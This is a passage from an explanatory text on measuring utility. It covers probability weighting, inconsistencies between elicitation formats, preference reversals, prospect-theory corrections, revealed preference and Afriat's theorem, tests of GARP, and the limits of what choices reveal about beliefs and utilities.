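| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. On the first eleven tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 pays the same as gamble 4. The remaining tickets pay the same within each pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 to prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4 as well. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and of $2,500,000 at 1, and let u be the utility of $500,000. Preferring gamble 1 means that u > 0.1 + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.1. Preferring gamble 4 means that 0.1 > 0.11u, which contradicts the first preference.

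Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar test on 156 money managers, using the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% took $25,000 for certain over a bet that paid $75,000 if the index gained more than 35 points, nothing if it gained 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. The second problem removed the $25,000 that both options paid when the index gained less than 30, and 77% now took the bet on $75,000. In all, 53% of the managers made both of these choices and so violated independence. They worked with risk for a living, and nobody had given them any probabilities to misread. (Whether people withdraw such choices once they see the conflict is a separate matter.)

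The usual explanation is probability weighting: people treat a change from 99% to 100% as larger than a change from 10% to 11%. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the following function to their students' choices between gambles and sure gains:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with a median γ of 0.61.

For a 50% chance, the numerator is about 0.655 and the denominator about 1.558, so the weight is 0.42, close to cautious Ana's 0.4. The formula overweights small chances, so 1% counts as nearly 6%, and underweights large ones, so 90% counts as 71%.

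Suppose someone who weights chances like this has a utility of 0.5 for some outcome. In a standard gamble, they will choose the gamble over that outcome only once the *weight* on the best outcome reaches 0.5. This happens at a probability of about 0.65, so the analyst will record a utility of 0.65. Changing only the unit and zero point of the utilities would be harmless, but this error changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. True utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 come out as about 0.18, 0.65 and 0.93, so the analyst would think the first step was much bigger than the second, when the two are equal.

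The students' median answers show how badly expected utility can fit. They valued a 25% chance of $100 at $25, a 50% chance of $100 at $36, and a 50% chance of $50 at $21. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first two answers give $25 a utility of 0.25 and $36 a utility of 0.5. The third gives $21 half the utility of $50. Since $50 has more utility than $36, $21 must have a utility above 0.25, which would make it worth more than $25. Any one student may not have given all three answers, but 22 of the 25 showed the full pattern that the weighting function predicts. They avoided risk with likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it with unlikely gains and likely losses.

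### Two formats that should agree

Weighting can't explain every disagreement between the methods. Suppose someone finds $36 as good as a 50% chance of $100. If the analyst later asks what chance of $100 is as good as $36, the answer should be 50%, even if the person gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, because the weight is the same in both questions.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, used linked questions of this kind in four experiments. Some participants started with the certainty equivalent and later answered the standard gamble, while others did the reverse. The experiments tested gains and losses separately. They found serious inconsistencies in all four. According to the summary in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), the standard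 gamble gave systematically higher utilities. Random error could also have biased the answers, but not in this pattern. Hershey and Schoemaker also considered anchoring, regret and three other explanations, but none was enough by itself.

A change of reference point did fit the results. In the standard gamble, the $36 stays fixed while the odds vary, so people start to think of it as theirs. The gamble then looks like a chance to gain $64 or lose $36, and people dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman's median student weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. With that figure and their weighting functions, someone who had valued a 50% chance of $100 at $36 would demand about a 70% chance of $100 before giving up a sure $36. The analyst would put the utility of $36 at 0.5 from the first answer and about 0.7 from the second.

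### Choosing and pricing

The change of reference point leaves the order of the outcomes alone. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that a change of question can reverse a person's order of preference between two gambles. They paired bets with nearly equal average winnings, for example:

- a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
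- a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

In their first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. For 127 students, this happened in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. When students had chosen the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time. Carelessness should have produced reversals in both directions, and the students had mostly described their preferences as stronger than "slight".

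This first experiment used imaginary bets. In another, 14 students played for money after long instructions on why stating their true price was in their interest. They made each choice and named each price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so sometimes. Reversals were less common, though still frequent, when the researchers asked students for the most they would pay to play a bet rather than the price at which they would sell it. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, which they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

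Their explanation is that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. A comparison across 49 pairs of bets supports this. The amount people could win affected only the prices they named, and the amount they could lose affected only their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that utilities inferred from either kind of answer "should be regarded with suspicion". An analyst using certainty equivalents therefore has a good reason to find them through a series of choices, as Tversky and Kahneman did, instead of asking for a price.

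### Correcting the answers

If the distortions are regular enough, the analyst might be able to remove them by calculation. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed to do this with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. Their idea was to use prospect theory, which includes both probability weighting and the extra weight on losses, to describe how people answer, and to keep expected utility for working out what they should do. An answer of p in the certainty equivalent format becomes w(p). In the standard gamble it becomes

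u(x) = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p)),

where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses, which has the same form with 0.69 in place of 0.61. The formula assumes that the person treats x as what they already have, and it finds the utility at which the weighted gain balances the weighted loss. For the sure $36, the answers of 0.5 and 0.7 both become 0.42. In Bleichrodt and colleagues' own experiment, too, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two formats.

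The correction did less well in the wider test of 2005, in which 65 economics students answered questions in five formats about living with two states of ill health. Under expected utility, with years of life valued equally, six to nine of the ten comparisons between formats showed significant differences, depending on the health state and the number of years. Using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates reduced this to four to seven. Estimates fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to one to four, but getting them requires asking many more questions. Researchers have also raised doubts about the theory behind the correction. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout found that it explained their experimental data poorly, and in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) strongly rejected its account of probability weighting.

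Andreoni and Sprenger also found that expected utility does well when nothing on offer is close to certain, and fails near certainty for about 40% of people. That suggests removing sure things from the question instead of correcting the answers afterward. McCord and de Neufville's method does this by comparing two lotteries. In the 2005 study, for example, the students had to find the chance r of 24 years in full health, with death otherwise, that was as good as a 35% chance of 24 years with moderate pain and some trouble walking. The utility of that health state is r/0.35, and the median answer put it at 0.49, compared with 0.68 from the standard gamble. Two formats that compared lotteries with lotteries did not differ significantly from each other under the simplest version of expected utility, which makes them a better first choice than adjusting standard gamble answers with a correction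 based on 25 graduate students.

Infante and colleagues have a more basic objection, which better estimates would not resolve. The correction treats weighting and loss aversion as errors, and whatever is left as the person's real preferences. But expected utility theory only rules out certain combinations of choices, so it cannot settle whether someone who chose gambles 1 and 4 should have chosen 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. Bleichrodt and colleagues see the inconsistencies as faults in the measuring instrument, and recommend the correction only when the analyst cannot discuss the answers with the person. A doctor might have to use it, for instance, if she had only an unconscious patient's old survey answers.

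What the analyst counts as an error can change the advice. The traveller's answer of 3/4 for Bangkok put it well above a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, which is worth 0.5. Correcting for probability weighting alone lowers Bangkok to 0.57, which still beats the coin toss. Correcting for loss aversion as well lowers it to 0.46, so the analyst would recommend the coin toss, which the traveller would turn down in favour of Bangkok. Treating a 75% chance as if it were 57% looks like a mistake, but the traveller might well stand by minding a loss more than an equal gain.

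## Working backwards from purchases and other observed choices

Economists call a preference inferred from what someone chose when other options were available a revealed preference. For example, an analyst who has a shopper's receipts and knows the prices can work out what else the shopper could have bought for the same money. With only the receipts, the analyst cannot vary the odds in a lottery until the shopper is indifferent, or ask a second question to check the first. But because nobody questioned the shopper, the question formats that distort answers about lotteries cannot have distorted her choices.

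### From Samuelson to Afriat

Suppose the shopper buys only rice and beans, and let (4, 1) stand for four kilos of rice and one of beans. If she buys one basket when another would have cost no more, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second would have cost less, she reveals that she strictly prefers the first, because she could have bought the second and spent the change on more rice or beans.

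That last step assumes she always wants more. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because any purchases could have been made by a person who is indifferent between all baskets, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

In 1938 Samuelson proposed what economists now call the weak axiom: if someone reveals a preference for one basket over another, they should not reveal the opposite on another occasion. He denied that his theory had any bearing on welfare. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to chains of revealed preferences of any length. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, both assumed that the economist could observe what the person would buy at every combination of prices and income. Actual records cover only a finite number of purchases.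 Sydney Afriat worked out what such records can establish in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a paper he circulated in 1964 and published in 1967.

Afriat's condition is now called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, a name Hal Varian gave it. Let xₜ be the basket bought on occasion t, pₜ the prices on that occasion, and pₜ·x the cost of a basket x at those prices. The basket xₜ is revealed preferred to x if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x, and strictly revealed preferred if pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·x. A list of purchases satisfies GARP if it contains no chain in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

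The shortest possible violation takes two purchases:

| Prices of rice and beans | Basket bought | Cost | Basket passed over | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1, $2 | (1, 4) | $9 | (4, 1) | $6 |
| $2, $1 | (4, 1) | $9 | (1, 4) | $6 |

Her choice on the first day reveals a strict preference for (1, 4) over (4, 1), and her choice on the second day reveals the opposite. No utility function that rises with the amount of food fits both choices. She also spent $18 on two baskets that would have cost $12 if she had bought each on the other day.

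With only two goods, an analyst need only look for pairs like this. Crawford and Tian (2026) note in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that with three or more goods, longer cycles matter too. A shopper's choices can then form a cycle, as the stamp collector's did, even when no two purchases contradict each other.

### Building a utility function from receipts

It is obvious that someone who maximises a utility function of this kind will satisfy GARP. Afriat's theorem adds the converse. For any finite list of purchases, the following are equivalent:

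1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ above zero, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
3. A continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits all the purchases. (Concave means, roughly, that extra amounts add less and less.)

In Demuynck and Hjertstrand's interpretation of the inequalities in the second condition, uₜ is the utility of the basket bought on day t, and λₜ is how much utility an extra dollar would have brought that day. If basket s would have cost $3 more than basket t on day t, its utility can be higher than basket t's by at most 3λₜ. If it would have cost $3 less, its utility must be lower by at least 3λₜ. A computer can find numbers that satisfy the inequalities, or show that there are none, by solving a standard linear programming problem.

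Given the numbers, the analyst can write down a utility function for every basket, including those nobody bought:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Each purchase puts a ceiling on the utility of every basket, and U(x) is the lowest of the ceilings on x. The ceiling from purchase t is uₜ for a basket that cost the same as xₜ that day and lower for a cheaper one, so nothing she could have afforded that day has a utility above uₜ. The basket she bought, xₜ, has a utility of exactly uₜ, because the inequalities ensure that no other purchase puts a lower ceiling on it. So U ranks xₜ at least as high as everything else within her budget that day.

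Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*, work through a case with three purchases, which I have turned into rice and beans:

| Prices | Basket bought | u | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1, $2 | (4, 1) | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| $2, $2 | (2, 2) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $2, $1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 1/2 |

For a basket with r kilos of rice and b of beans, the three ceilings simplify to (r + 2b)/8, (r + b − 3)/2 and (2r + b − 5)/2. For (2, 2) they are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, so its utility is 1/2, as it should be. For (3, 2), which she never bought, they are 7/8, 1 and 3/2, so its utility is 7/8, higher than that of any basket she bought.

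### Why the result is only an order

The utilities in the table put (2, 2) two thirds of the way from (2, 1) to (4, 1). Cubing them gives 0, 1/8 and 27/64, which puts (2, 2) less than a third of the way. But a shopper who maximised the cube of U would buy the same baskets at all prices, because cubing never changes which of two numbers is larger. The same is true of any other transformation that preserves order. Purchases of things the shopper is sure to get therefore reveal only ordinal utility, however many purchases the analyst observes.

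The concavity in Afriat's theorem comes from this freedom. Polisson and Renou show that because many sets of numbers represent the same preference order, the analyst can always pick one that extends to a concave function. The recovered function's concavity is therefore not evidence that rice and beans bring the shopper diminishing satisfaction. Samuelson had noticed in 1950 that shoppers facing fixed prices never settle on baskets where their indifference curves bow away from the origin, and he called such points "shrouded in eternal darkness".

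More complicated prices can reveal something about them. In a shop that adds a surcharge for large amounts of either food, (4, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4) might all use up the same budget. Suppose a shopper buys (4, 0) one week and (0, 4) the next. These choices satisfy GARP, since she may be indifferent between the two baskets. But if she liked mixtures, she would find (2, 2) at least as good as either, and so at least as good as (3, 3), which she turned down. That can't be true if she prefers more food to less, because (3, 3) has more of both. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) gives a general test for a liking for mixtures and an efficient way to run it. It also shows that the test adds nothing to GARP when prices are fixed, or when the set of baskets beyond the budget is convex, as it can be with bulk discounts.

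Even the ranking of baskets is incomplete. The three receipts in the last table imply, through comparisons with (2, 2) and (2, 1), that the shopper prefers (4, 1) to (1, 3), although she could not have afforded (1, 3) on the day she bought (4, 1). But they do not settle whether she prefers (4, 1) to (3, 2). To check this, an analyst can add an imaginary fourth receipt. If she had bought (4, 1) for $9 when (3, 2) cost $8, the four purchases would still satisfy GARP, so some utility function fits the real receipts and ranks (4, 1) higher. GARP would also hold if she had instead bought (3, 2) for $7 when (4, 1) cost $6, so another utility function fits the real receipts and ranks (3, 2) higher. The figure of 7/8 for (3, 2) came from the choice of formula. The data only set bounds: some baskets must be better than a given one, some must be no better, and the analyst should not claim to know how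 the rest compare.

### Purchases under risk

Financial markets sell assets that pay off only in some circumstances, and buying them gives information about utility differences that buying groceries does not. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads costs 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it lands tails costs 30 cents. An investor spends $18 on h heads tickets and t tails tickets. If she maximises expected utility, she chooses h and t to make ½u(h) + ½u(t) as large as her budget allows.

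At the best mix, moving a cent from one kind of ticket to the other cannot help. Write u′ for marginal utility, the rate at which utility rises with an extra dollar. A dollar spent on heads tickets adds ½u′(h)/0.60, and one spent on tails tickets adds ½u′(t)/0.30. These must be equal, so

u′(h) / u′(t) = 0.60 / 0.30 = 2.

Suppose she buys 10 heads tickets and 40 tails tickets. Then an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her when she has $10 as when she has $40. The square root function fits this purchase. The cube of that function ranks sure amounts of money in the same order but doesn't fit, because someone maximising its expected value would spend all $18 on tails tickets.

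By changing the prices and the budget, the analyst can learn the ratio between the marginal utilities of any two amounts the person might hold. Choosing a value for one marginal utility then fixes all the others, and adding them up gives u, apart from its starting point. The chosen value and the starting point are both arbitrary, and they correspond to the a and b of a positive affine transformation. Echenique (2019) explains in *New developments in revealed preference theory* that if the coin is biased but its bias is known, the same equation holds once the analyst divides each price by the probability of its outcome.

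Like the lottery questions, this method requires the investor to maximise expected utility, and similar errors follow if she doesn't. If cautious Ana, who gives the better prize a weight of 0.4, had bought the same tickets, an extra dollar would be worth only a third more to her at $10 than at $40. An analyst who assumed expected utility would conclude that it was worth twice as much at $10 as at $40.

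Some purchases would expose the error. Echenique points out that an investor who dislikes risk and maximises expected utility never buys more of the more expensive ticket than of the cheaper one when the outcomes are equally likely. Across two purchases, if she holds more heads tickets and fewer tails tickets in March than in April, then the price of heads tickets relative to tails tickets cannot have been higher in March. Neither condition exposes the error in a single purchase like cautious Ana's above, but a full test generalises them to any number of purchases and outcomes, and it is stricter than GARP.

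Most real assets depend on events with no agreed probability, so the analyst has to separate belief from desire, as Ramsey did. If b is the investor's degree of belief in rain, the price ratio of rain tickets to dry-weather tickets equals the ratio of their marginal utilities multiplied by b/(1 − b). When she buys equal numbers of both, the marginal utilities cancel, so if a rain ticket costs a third as much as a dry-weather one, b is 1/4. This calculation relies on Savage's assumption that a dollar is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun, which would be a poor assumption for a farmer.

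### What a growing record can deliver

Ratios from three tickets don't determine a whole curve, but under some conditions an analyst can get close to a person's true preferences by collecting more choices. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers Bob a series of paired options and looks for preferences that fit all his choices so far. They prove that, under some technical conditions, any fitting preferences she picks will converge on Bob's own as the pairs come to cover the range of options. The main condition is that whenever Bob finds one option at least as good as another, there are options very close to these two between which he has a strict preference. This rules out broad bands of indifference, which Alice could not detect from Bob's choices.

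Bob may also make mistakes. If he picks his preferred option more than half the time, Alice can look for the preference that conflicts with the fewest of his choices, and her estimate will still converge. She does not need to know how often he errs.

Recovering a utility function is harder than recovering preferences, even where the function is unique in theory up to its unit and zero. Suppose Alice doubles the size of her unit after each batch of choices, which halves all the numbers. Each function may represent Bob's preferences perfectly, but the numbers shrink towards zero, and a function that gives every option zero doesn't represent his preferences. Keeping the unit fixed would solve the problem in this example. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives a general result for bets that pay money, assuming Bob prefers a bet that pays more whatever happens. If Alice's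 estimates of his preferences converge, then in the usual models her estimates of his utilities and degrees of belief also converge.

These theorems are more reassuring about the method than about any particular person. They describe what happens as the number of observed choices grows without limit, and they assume that Bob has one fixed preference throughout. A household's receipts may cover several years, a new baby and a change of diet, so collecting more of them can make that assumption less plausible even as the estimate looks more precise.

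### Measuring how far purchases are from consistent

Real purchases often violate GARP, and strictly speaking no increasing utility function then fits them. Varian argued that for most purposes people who nearly maximise are as good as people who do so exactly, and economists have devised several ways to measure "nearly". Applied to the pair of purchases that violated GARP, they give:

| Measure | What it finds | Result |
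| --- | --- | --- |
| Afriat index | the largest share e such that the cycles disappear if each purchase counts only against baskets costing up to e times what she spent | 2/3 |
| Varian index | the same, but with a separate share for each purchase | 1 for one purchase, just under 2/3 for the other |
| Houtman–Maks index | the fewest purchases to discard | 1 of 2 |
| Money pump index | what a trader could extract, as a share of spending | $6 of $18 |
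| Minimum cost index | the cheapest set of comparisons to ignore | $3 |

An Afriat index of 2/3 means that a person may have wasted up to a third of her money on some occasion, even judged by the utility function that makes her choices look least wasteful.

Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no index can both give a perfect score exactly when the purchases are consistent and change only slightly when the purchases do. In their example, someone buys (4, 4) at prices of $2 and $1, when (2, 5) is cheaper, and buys (2, 5) at prices of $1 and $2, when (4, 4) costs the same. This violates GARP. If they had bought (3.99, 4.02) instead of (4, 4), there would be no violation, because that bundle costs three cents more than (2, 5) at the second prices. The Afriat index gives both records a perfect score, even though one violates GARP. The Houtman–Maks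 index tells them apart, but it jumps from no discarded purchases to one over this small difference.

Chen and colleagues also show that for most of these measures, a best-fitting utility function may not exist. The analyst can keep finding functions that fit slightly better without ever reaching a best one, much as the share in the Varian row can approach 2/3 but not equal it. They suggest reporting only robust preferences. One basket is robustly preferred to another if there is some utility function such that every function fitting the data at least as well ranks the first basket at least as high as the second. They used this definition to calculate how much more of other drinks American households would need to make up for a 25% cut in soda. The results from three measures broadly agreed, and the Varian index gave the tightest bounds. Reporting robust preferences seems a better way to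 use imperfect data than picking one function and trusting its numbers.

None of the measures identifies what went wrong. The shopper with the inconsistent baskets may have been thinking of the other day's prices, in which case both her purchases make sense. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) shows how to recover a buyer's true utility function from purchases that contain such mistakes, provided that the prices in her head follow the same distribution as the real ones and that each dollar left over adds the same amount to her utility. But she may instead have never noticed the cheaper basket, her tastes may have changed, or her husband may have done the shopping on the second day. A receipt for the whole household is weak evidence about either partner. Economists who test household purchases often find that no single utility function fits them,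 and Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe models in which each partner has a separate utility function and the two bargain.

### When almost anything would pass

A good score is informative only if the shopper could easily have got a bad one. In the violation, the shopper had $9 to spend each time, once at prices of $1 and $2 and once at prices of $2 and $1. To violate GARP with these budgets, she has to spend less than a third of her money on the cheaper food both times. If she divided her money at random, with every division equally likely, she would do this one time in nine. So eight in nine shoppers who chose at random would look like perfect maximisers of utility.

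Economists call the share of random shoppers who fail the test its power. Demuynck and Hjertstrand recommend a measure called predictive success, which is the share of real shoppers who pass minus the share of random shoppers who pass. A score near 1 means the theory rules out a lot and people still conform to it, while a score near 0 means real shoppers pass about as often as random ones.

People might make more mistakes when choosing among more goods, but the test becomes less able to catch them. Crawford and Tian prove that as the number of goods grows and the number of purchases stays fixed, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast, as long as relative prices keep varying but stay within bounds. In one of their examples with two budgets, adding a third good raises the share from 82% to 95%. Violating GARP requires a cycle, and a cycle needs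 at least one basket heavily tilted towards goods that were relatively cheap at another day's prices. When a shopper spreads money at random over many goods, the tilts mostly cancel out, just as a long run of coin tosses rarely comes out nearly all heads.

The effect is large in datasets of realistic size. Crawford and Tian based their simulations on prices paid by 2,100 households around Denver between 1993 and 1995. With ten purchases, more than 90% of random behaviour passes the test once there are nine goods, and 99.96% passes with 24. Even if every real shopper passed with 24 goods, predictive success would be only 0.0004. Observing more purchases weakens the effect but does not eliminate it. With 50 purchases, 95% of random behaviour passes at 20 goods.

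An analyst can restore the test's power by assuming that preferences are separable, for example that how someone ranks drinks does not depend on what they eat. Dividing the 24 goods into three groups of eight lowers the share of random behaviour that passes to at most 73%, and six groups of four to at most 7%. But a shopper who fails may then be consistent and like different drinks with different meals. In an experiment, the researcher can instead raise power by choosing budgets that cross often. With one such design of 25 budgets and 20 goods, 60% of random behaviour would pass, compared with 99% for budgets drawn like the Denver prices.

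Random spending is also a weak benchmark, because few people choose their purchases at random. A shopper who buys the same basket every week without looking at the prices can never violate GARP, because a basket cannot cost less than itself. Her purchases fit a utility function perfectly, even though she may never have compared that basket with any other.

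## What the choices fix and what they leave open

If Ana ranks gambles by expected utility, her answers about coin flips fix her utilities for the five jobs up to a positive affine transformation. But this result applies only to numbers we combine by averaging, and it doesn't establish what the differences between those numbers mean.

### What survives a change of scale

Here are Ana's utilities with two transformations of them:

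| Job | u | 3u + 7 | u² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Museum | 0.75 | 9.25 | 0.5625 |
| Teaching | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| Civil service | 0.25 | 7.75 | 0.0625 |
| Sales | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Suppose she can choose between the museum job for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the research job and a 40% chance of the sales job. The museum job has the higher expected utility on the first scale (0.75 to 0.6) and on the second (9.25 to 8.8). These two scales differ only in unit and zero point, so they rank all gambles the same way. On the third scale, u², the lottery has the higher expected utility (0.6 to 0.5625), so an analyst who used that scale would predict the wrong choice, even though it ranks the jobs correctly.

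Ratios of differences are the same on the first two scales. The step from sales to research is four times the step from teaching to the museum on both (1 versus 0.25 on the first, 3 versus 0.75 on the second). With u², it is only 3.2 times as large.

Because the zero point is arbitrary, putting sales at 0 does not mean that the job is worthless to Ana. To find out whether she would prefer sales to unemployment, the analyst has to include unemployment among the outcomes. The unit is arbitrary too, so someone who would be miserable in sales and someone who would hardly mind it could both have Ana's scale if they made the same trade-offs.

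So the numbers cannot be compared between people. Suppose Ben also has research at 1 and sales at 0, but has teaching at 0.7 where Ana has it at 0.5, and there is one research post and one teaching post for the two of them. Total utility is higher if Ana gets the research post, by 1.7 to 1.5. If the analyst doubles all of Ben's numbers, which fits his choices just as well, the total is higher if Ben gets it, by 2.5 to 2.4. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, distinguishes scales that are cardinal for each person separately from scales with a common standard for everyone. Ana's and Ben's separate choices can provide only the first kind.

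### Other ways of combining the numbers

Suppose a second analyst assigns 16 to research, 8 to the museum, 4 to teaching, 2 to the civil service and 1 to sales, and values a coin flip between two jobs by the geometric mean of their numbers, which is the square root of their product. A flip between research and sales comes to √(16 × 1) = 4, the same as teaching, and so does a flip between the museum and the civil service, at √(8 × 2) = 4. For other odds, the analyst raises each number to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. The lottery with a 60% chance of research and a 40% chance of sales comes to about 5.3, less than the museum's 8.

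This analyst will never disagree with the first one about what Ana prefers, because each new number is 16 raised to the power of the old one. Multiplying the powers together adds the exponents, so every gamble gets the value

16^(p₁u₁) × 16^(p₂u₂) × … = 16^EU,

which rises whenever EU does. Any base above 1 would work, including e, which gives exp(u).

Teaching was halfway between sales and research on the old scale, but on the new one it is 3 above sales and 12 below research. Multiplying all the new numbers by a positive constant or raising them all to the same positive power preserves the ranking of gambles by geometric mean, and no other change does. Each way of combining numbers has its own nearly unique scale, and we can't tell from Ana's choices which way is right.

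*Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) makes a parallel argument about beliefs. If p is the probability that fits someone's choices, the number 1/(1 − p) − 2 puts uncertain events in the same order, although it assigns 0 to a fair coin landing heads and 2 to an event with a 75% chance. The philosopher Lyle Zynda had concluded from such examples that only what all the descriptions of a person's beliefs share is real. On this view, Ana can think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is. Meacham and Weisberg think this view leaves out too much, because the size of the difference helps explain why people hesitate longer over two events they find about equally likely than over two they find far apart in likelihood.

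Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, answers that meaning in measurement is always relative to a rule connecting the numbers to something else. Once the analyst adopts the expected utility rule, numbers that fit some other rule are irrelevant. This seems right, and it is all an analyst needs to predict choices. On this view, the analyst can say that the step from sales to teaching and the step from teaching to research count as equal in Ana's gambles, in the sense that even chances of gaining one and losing the other cancel out.

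The representation theorem does not show that Ana has anything like these numbers in mind. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and has a good idea how, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. An analyst who applied a representation theorem to his preferences would recover the beliefs and desires he had before the blow. Even if no mind could work like this, that would be a fact about psychology, which the theorem does not establish. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that a probability function built from preferences need not match the person's degrees of belief.

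### Beliefs that offset utilities

Beliefs cause trouble even for an analyst who sticks to expected utility. A farmer is choosing between two contracts whose value depends on whether the summer is wet or dry. One description of her is that she thinks the two equally likely and values money the same in both. Another is that she gives a wet summer a probability of one third, but everything is worth twice as much to her if it comes. The payoffs below are in units of utility, before any doubling:

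| Contract | Payoff if wet | Payoff if dry | Value with beliefs ½ and ½ | Value with beliefs ⅓ and ⅔, wet payoffs doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 4⅔ |

The last column is always 4/3 of the one before it, so the two descriptions imply the same choice about every contract she could be offered. Her choices reveal only the products of belief and utility, so the same method works with any positive number in place of two. We can multiply her utilities in one state of the world by that number, divide her degree of belief in that state by it, and then rescale her beliefs so that they add up to one.

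Economists call utility that varies in this way state-dependent. Savage obtained a unique set of probabilities by assuming that utility does not vary with the state. His axioms require the farmer to rank outcomes in the same order whatever the weather, but she does that under both descriptions. Meacham and Weisberg point out that a person can satisfy every axiom without having the beliefs and utilities that the theorem assigns to them, and they think this is arguably true of ordinary people.

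More information can settle the matter. The economist Jacques Drèze considered people who can influence which state occurs. If the farmer would pay to make a wet summer more likely even though her income would be the same either way, the first description is wrong. Edi Karni and others have used people's preferences between gambles when they suppose that the states have particular probabilities. Lotteries with stated odds also avoid most of the difficulty, since few people care which numbered ticket wins them a prize. Without such information, an analyst can compare the farmer's gains within a wet summer, or within a dry one, because doubling them all doesn't change their ratios. But the analyst can't tell how likely she thinks a wet summer is, or whether a given gain would matter more to her in one summer than in the other.

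Richard Jeffrey's theory leaves still more open. A person only has to compare propositions by how much they would like them to be true. The value of "the harvest will be good or fair" is the average of the values of a good and a fair harvest, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. These two descriptions of the farmer fit the same preferences:

| Harvest | First belief | First utility | Second belief | Second utility |
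| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | ⅓ | 1 | ½ | ⅔ |
| Fair | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |
| Poor | ⅓ | −1 | ⅙ | −2 |

For example, "good or fair" is worth 0.5 on the first description and 0.4 on the second, while "fair or poor" is worth −0.5 and −⅔. Every other combination also keeps its place in the order. But even the ratios of differences change, since a fair harvest is halfway from poor to good on the first description and three quarters of the way on the second.

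In general, the same choices still fit if one replaces u with (a·u + b)/(c·u + d) and multiplies each degree of belief by the matching c·u + d. Here ad − bc must be positive, c·u + d must be positive for every value of u, and c and d must be chosen so that the beliefs still add up to one. Positive affine transformations are the special case in which c is zero. If utility has no upper limit and no lower limit, c has to be zero, so u is again unique up to positive affine transformations. Otherwise, the analyst can distinguish the farmer's two descriptions by asking how likely she thinks each harvest is. On the first she thinks a good and a poor harvest equally likely, and on the second she thinks a good one three times as likely. As Elliott notes, James Joyce's version of decision theory includes such comparisons of confidence as a separate ingredient from the start.

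### Caution as a separate attitude

In expected utility theory, caution about gambles has to show up in the shape of the utility function. The philosopher Lara Buchak separates the two. In her risk-weighted theory, a person has degrees of belief, a utility function, and a risk function r that turns probabilities into weights. One starts with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. If Ana's risk function were r(p) = p², a lottery giving her equal chances of sales, teaching and research would be worth

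0 + r(⅔) × 0.5 + r(⅓) × 0.5 ≈ 0.28,

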